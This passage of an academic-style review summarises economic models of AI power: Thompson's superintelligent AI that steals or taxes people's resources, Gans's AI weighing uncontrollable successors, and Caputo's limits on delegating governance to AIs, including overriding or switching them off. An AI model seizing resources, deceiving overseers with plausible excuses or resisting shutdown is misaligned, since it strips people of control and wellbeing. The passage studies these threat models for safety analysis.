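Scale is how much of the government's work goes through the system, and codification is how standardised the system's decisions are. The term μ₀ is the danger that would exist without the system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. Because scale and codification are multiplied together, expanding the system adds more danger when its decisions are more standardised.

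Codification also deters openly illegal acts, so its overall effect can change direction as codification increases. Suppose an autocratic government has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with open abuse and a 5 per cent chance of succeeding through actions that pass review. The chance that at least one works is 52.5 per cent. Moderate codification might change these figures to 20 and 30 per cent, which lowers the combined chance to 44 per cent. Further codification might change them to 10 and 50 per cent, which raises it to 55 per cent. Peterson proves that the effect reverses at most once if each further step in codification deters less open abuse than the one before.

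In Peterson's account, records reduce the danger when they help auditors, but predictable feedback to officials increases it. A government should therefore try to keep useful records without giving officials that feedback, rather than keep worse records. It can limit how many versions of a plan officials may test, separate the people who test plans from those who carry them out, and make it quicker to reverse abuses. In the example with 20 offices, allowing three attempts at each instead of ten reduces the chance of success from 87 to 45 per cent. If courts also reverse half of the remaining abuses before they do lasting damage, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

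These safeguards take time to build, but an AI system can expand quickly under pressure to save money. Peterson argues that a later democratic government may then repair only part of the system, because so many services depend on it.

One objection is that clearer rules leave less room for legally doubtful actions. Peterson accepts this, and the reversal can disappear if codification removes doubtful cases fast enough. Clear rules also have a benefit that the model omits. In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, people need a clear and stable public standard before they can resist abuse together. Limiting how often officials can test a plan would preserve that standard, but deliberately making the system's decisions unpredictable would weaken it.

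The paper contains no data, but it makes a prediction that researchers could test. After a change of government, agencies that rely more on automated review should see more of their important actions survive challenges. Researchers would have to rule out the possibility that those actions survived because they were lawful.

### When the AI is the strongest party

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes AI weakening people's influence over their governments without having to seize power. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that no government can control. It is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which it can either buy from the people who own it or steal.

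Thompson begins with a government that is still strong enough to punish the AI. People will punish a theft only if doing so costs them less than letting it go. If a theft costs them 10 and a sanction costs 6, they will impose the sanction, so the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it. If the sanction costs 12, they won't impose it, so the AI steals the zinc. The AI's restraint therefore depends on whether people meet an enforcement constraint of their own.

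Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. People can't stop it from taking their zinc, but they can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, T what it gets each period by taking a moderate amount, and L what it gets each later period once people have moved. If the AI values a payment next period at δ times the same payment now, it takes the moderate amount when

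δ(S − L) ≥ S − T

The left side is what it would lose next period by taking everything, discounted to today, and the right side is what it would gain now. If S is 10, T is 4 and L is 1, δ has to be at least two-thirds. At that value, taking 4 every period is worth 12, the same as taking 10 now and 1 in every later period. If the rivals agreed to take everything, people would gain nothing by moving.

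The same condition applies when the AI has no rivals and people have nowhere else to go. L is now what the AI gets once people have little reason to produce. Like Olson's stationary bandit, the AI taxes people instead of taking everything if it is patient enough.

Thompson's model includes only the temptation to expropriate, because the AI never has to settle disputes between people. But an AI that taxed people could gain from enforcing their contracts, just as Olson's bandit could gain from building a road.

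Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it could back itself up and live indefinitely. But an AI that expects its developer or a rival to replace it has a short time horizon. If it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving to the next period and cares only about what it gets while it survives, δ can't be more than 0.5, and the AI in the example would take everything.

For the same reason, Thompson warns against designing AIs to care only about the near future. Some safety researchers favour such designs because a short-sighted AI has less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Short-sightedness may help prevent an AI from gaining power, but it makes the AI more dangerous if it gains power anyway.

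In Thompson's last version, the AI has only one chance to take from people and no stake in their future. People respond by producing only enough zinc for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, but it can pay in advance for more. It does so when

β ≥ I/E

where E is what it gains from trade, I is what it gains by ignoring people and working elsewhere, and β is how much it values a later payment compared with an immediate one. If trade is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 4, β has to be at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they continue to produce only for themselves.

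The model's payoffs seem to contradict Thompson's claim that people are worse off in this last case than under an AI that taxes them. A patient AI gives people as much as they would get from ordinary trade, while a taxing AI gives them nothing. People do this well under a patient AI because the model assumes that it can't force them to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient AI would keep its slaves healthy so that they produced more. Such an AI would meet Thompson's condition for restraint, but few people would consider this a good outcome.

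### An AI that can produce without people

In Thompson's model, the AI taxes people rather than expropriating them only if it would lose income when they stopped producing. If machines could mine the zinc instead, L, the AI's income without people, would rise. In the example, raising L from 1 to 3 raises the minimum δ, the AI's patience, from about 0.67 to 0.86. If L reaches 4, no AI will hold back, however patient it is, because it earns as much without people as it does by taxing them. The ruler with automated factories has the same weak incentive to hold back.

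Thompson partly answers this objection with the principle of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything might leave zinc mining to them and use its own computing power for harder problems. This is a reasonable answer if computing power is scarce and people don't use up anything else the AI could use. But people need land and energy. Suppose the resources that keep a miner alive let her produce zinc worth 5, while a machine could use them to produce zinc worth 8. The AI would do better to give those resources to the machine.

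Thompson also argues that an AI that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them. It might still harm them by accident, for instance through pollution, and they could pay it to stop. But an AI that doesn't need human workers may still want the land and energy that people use. It would also have no reason to accept payment in anything it could produce or take for itself.

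Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But once an AI can replace human production, people who can neither punish it nor leave are in danger even if it is perfectly patient.

An AI might also hold back before it gained so much power. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considers an AI that wants only paperclips and could improve itself by developing AIs better at gaining power. The first AI might be unable to control these new AIs, just as people might be unable to control it, and it could lose the resources it uses to make paperclips. Gans shows that, for some forms of self-improvement, the AI would choose not to let these power-gaining abilities develop.

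For example, suppose the AI has 100 units of resources. A more powerful AI could bring in another 50 but has a 40 per cent chance of keeping everything for itself. The first AI would have 90 units on average if it created the second, so it does better not to. If the risk were below a third, it would go ahead.

Gans's argument doesn't depend on the AI needing people, so it avoids the main objection to Thompson's. But it assumes the AI can't reliably control what it creates, whereas Thompson assumes a superintelligent AI could. Research on controlling AI might weaken the restraint Gans describes, because an AI could use the same methods on the AIs it built.

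### Limits on what people delegate

People can decide in advance which enforcement decisions to give to AI. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for suitable limits on such delegation. Congress and the courts often know less than the agencies they oversee, and an agency may drift from its original purpose. People who delegate decisions to an AI face both problems.

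Under American law, Congress has to give an agency a principle to guide its decisions, and Caputo suggests doing the same for an AI. People might keep, or at least closely supervise, some decisions, such as where to set the most important risk thresholds and how armies use autonomous weapons. An AI would have to give reasons for its decisions and respond to public comments. It could, for example, research and propose how capable a model must be before its developer has to run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal.

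A narrow mandate reduces what an AI enforcer can take, and a duty to give reasons makes it easier to tell when the enforcer has taken too much. Courts expect agencies to give their true reasons instead of inventing plausible ones afterwards. Caputo thinks people may eventually be able to check an AI's reasons better than they can check an official's, by studying the model's internal workings or monitoring the reasoning it writes out. If those methods don't work, a duty to give reasons may only encourage an AI to write convincing excuses.

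Human approval can also become a formality. Karanicolas warns that people don't always review automated decisions meaningfully. An official who must approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Caputo would require human approval only for some decisions, such as a large change in how a company divides its safety testing, so reviewers would have more time for each one.

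Congress can rewrite an agency's powers or cut off its money, and the agency can't stop it. Caputo's limits would restrain an AI in the same way only if people could still overrule it or switch it off without its help.
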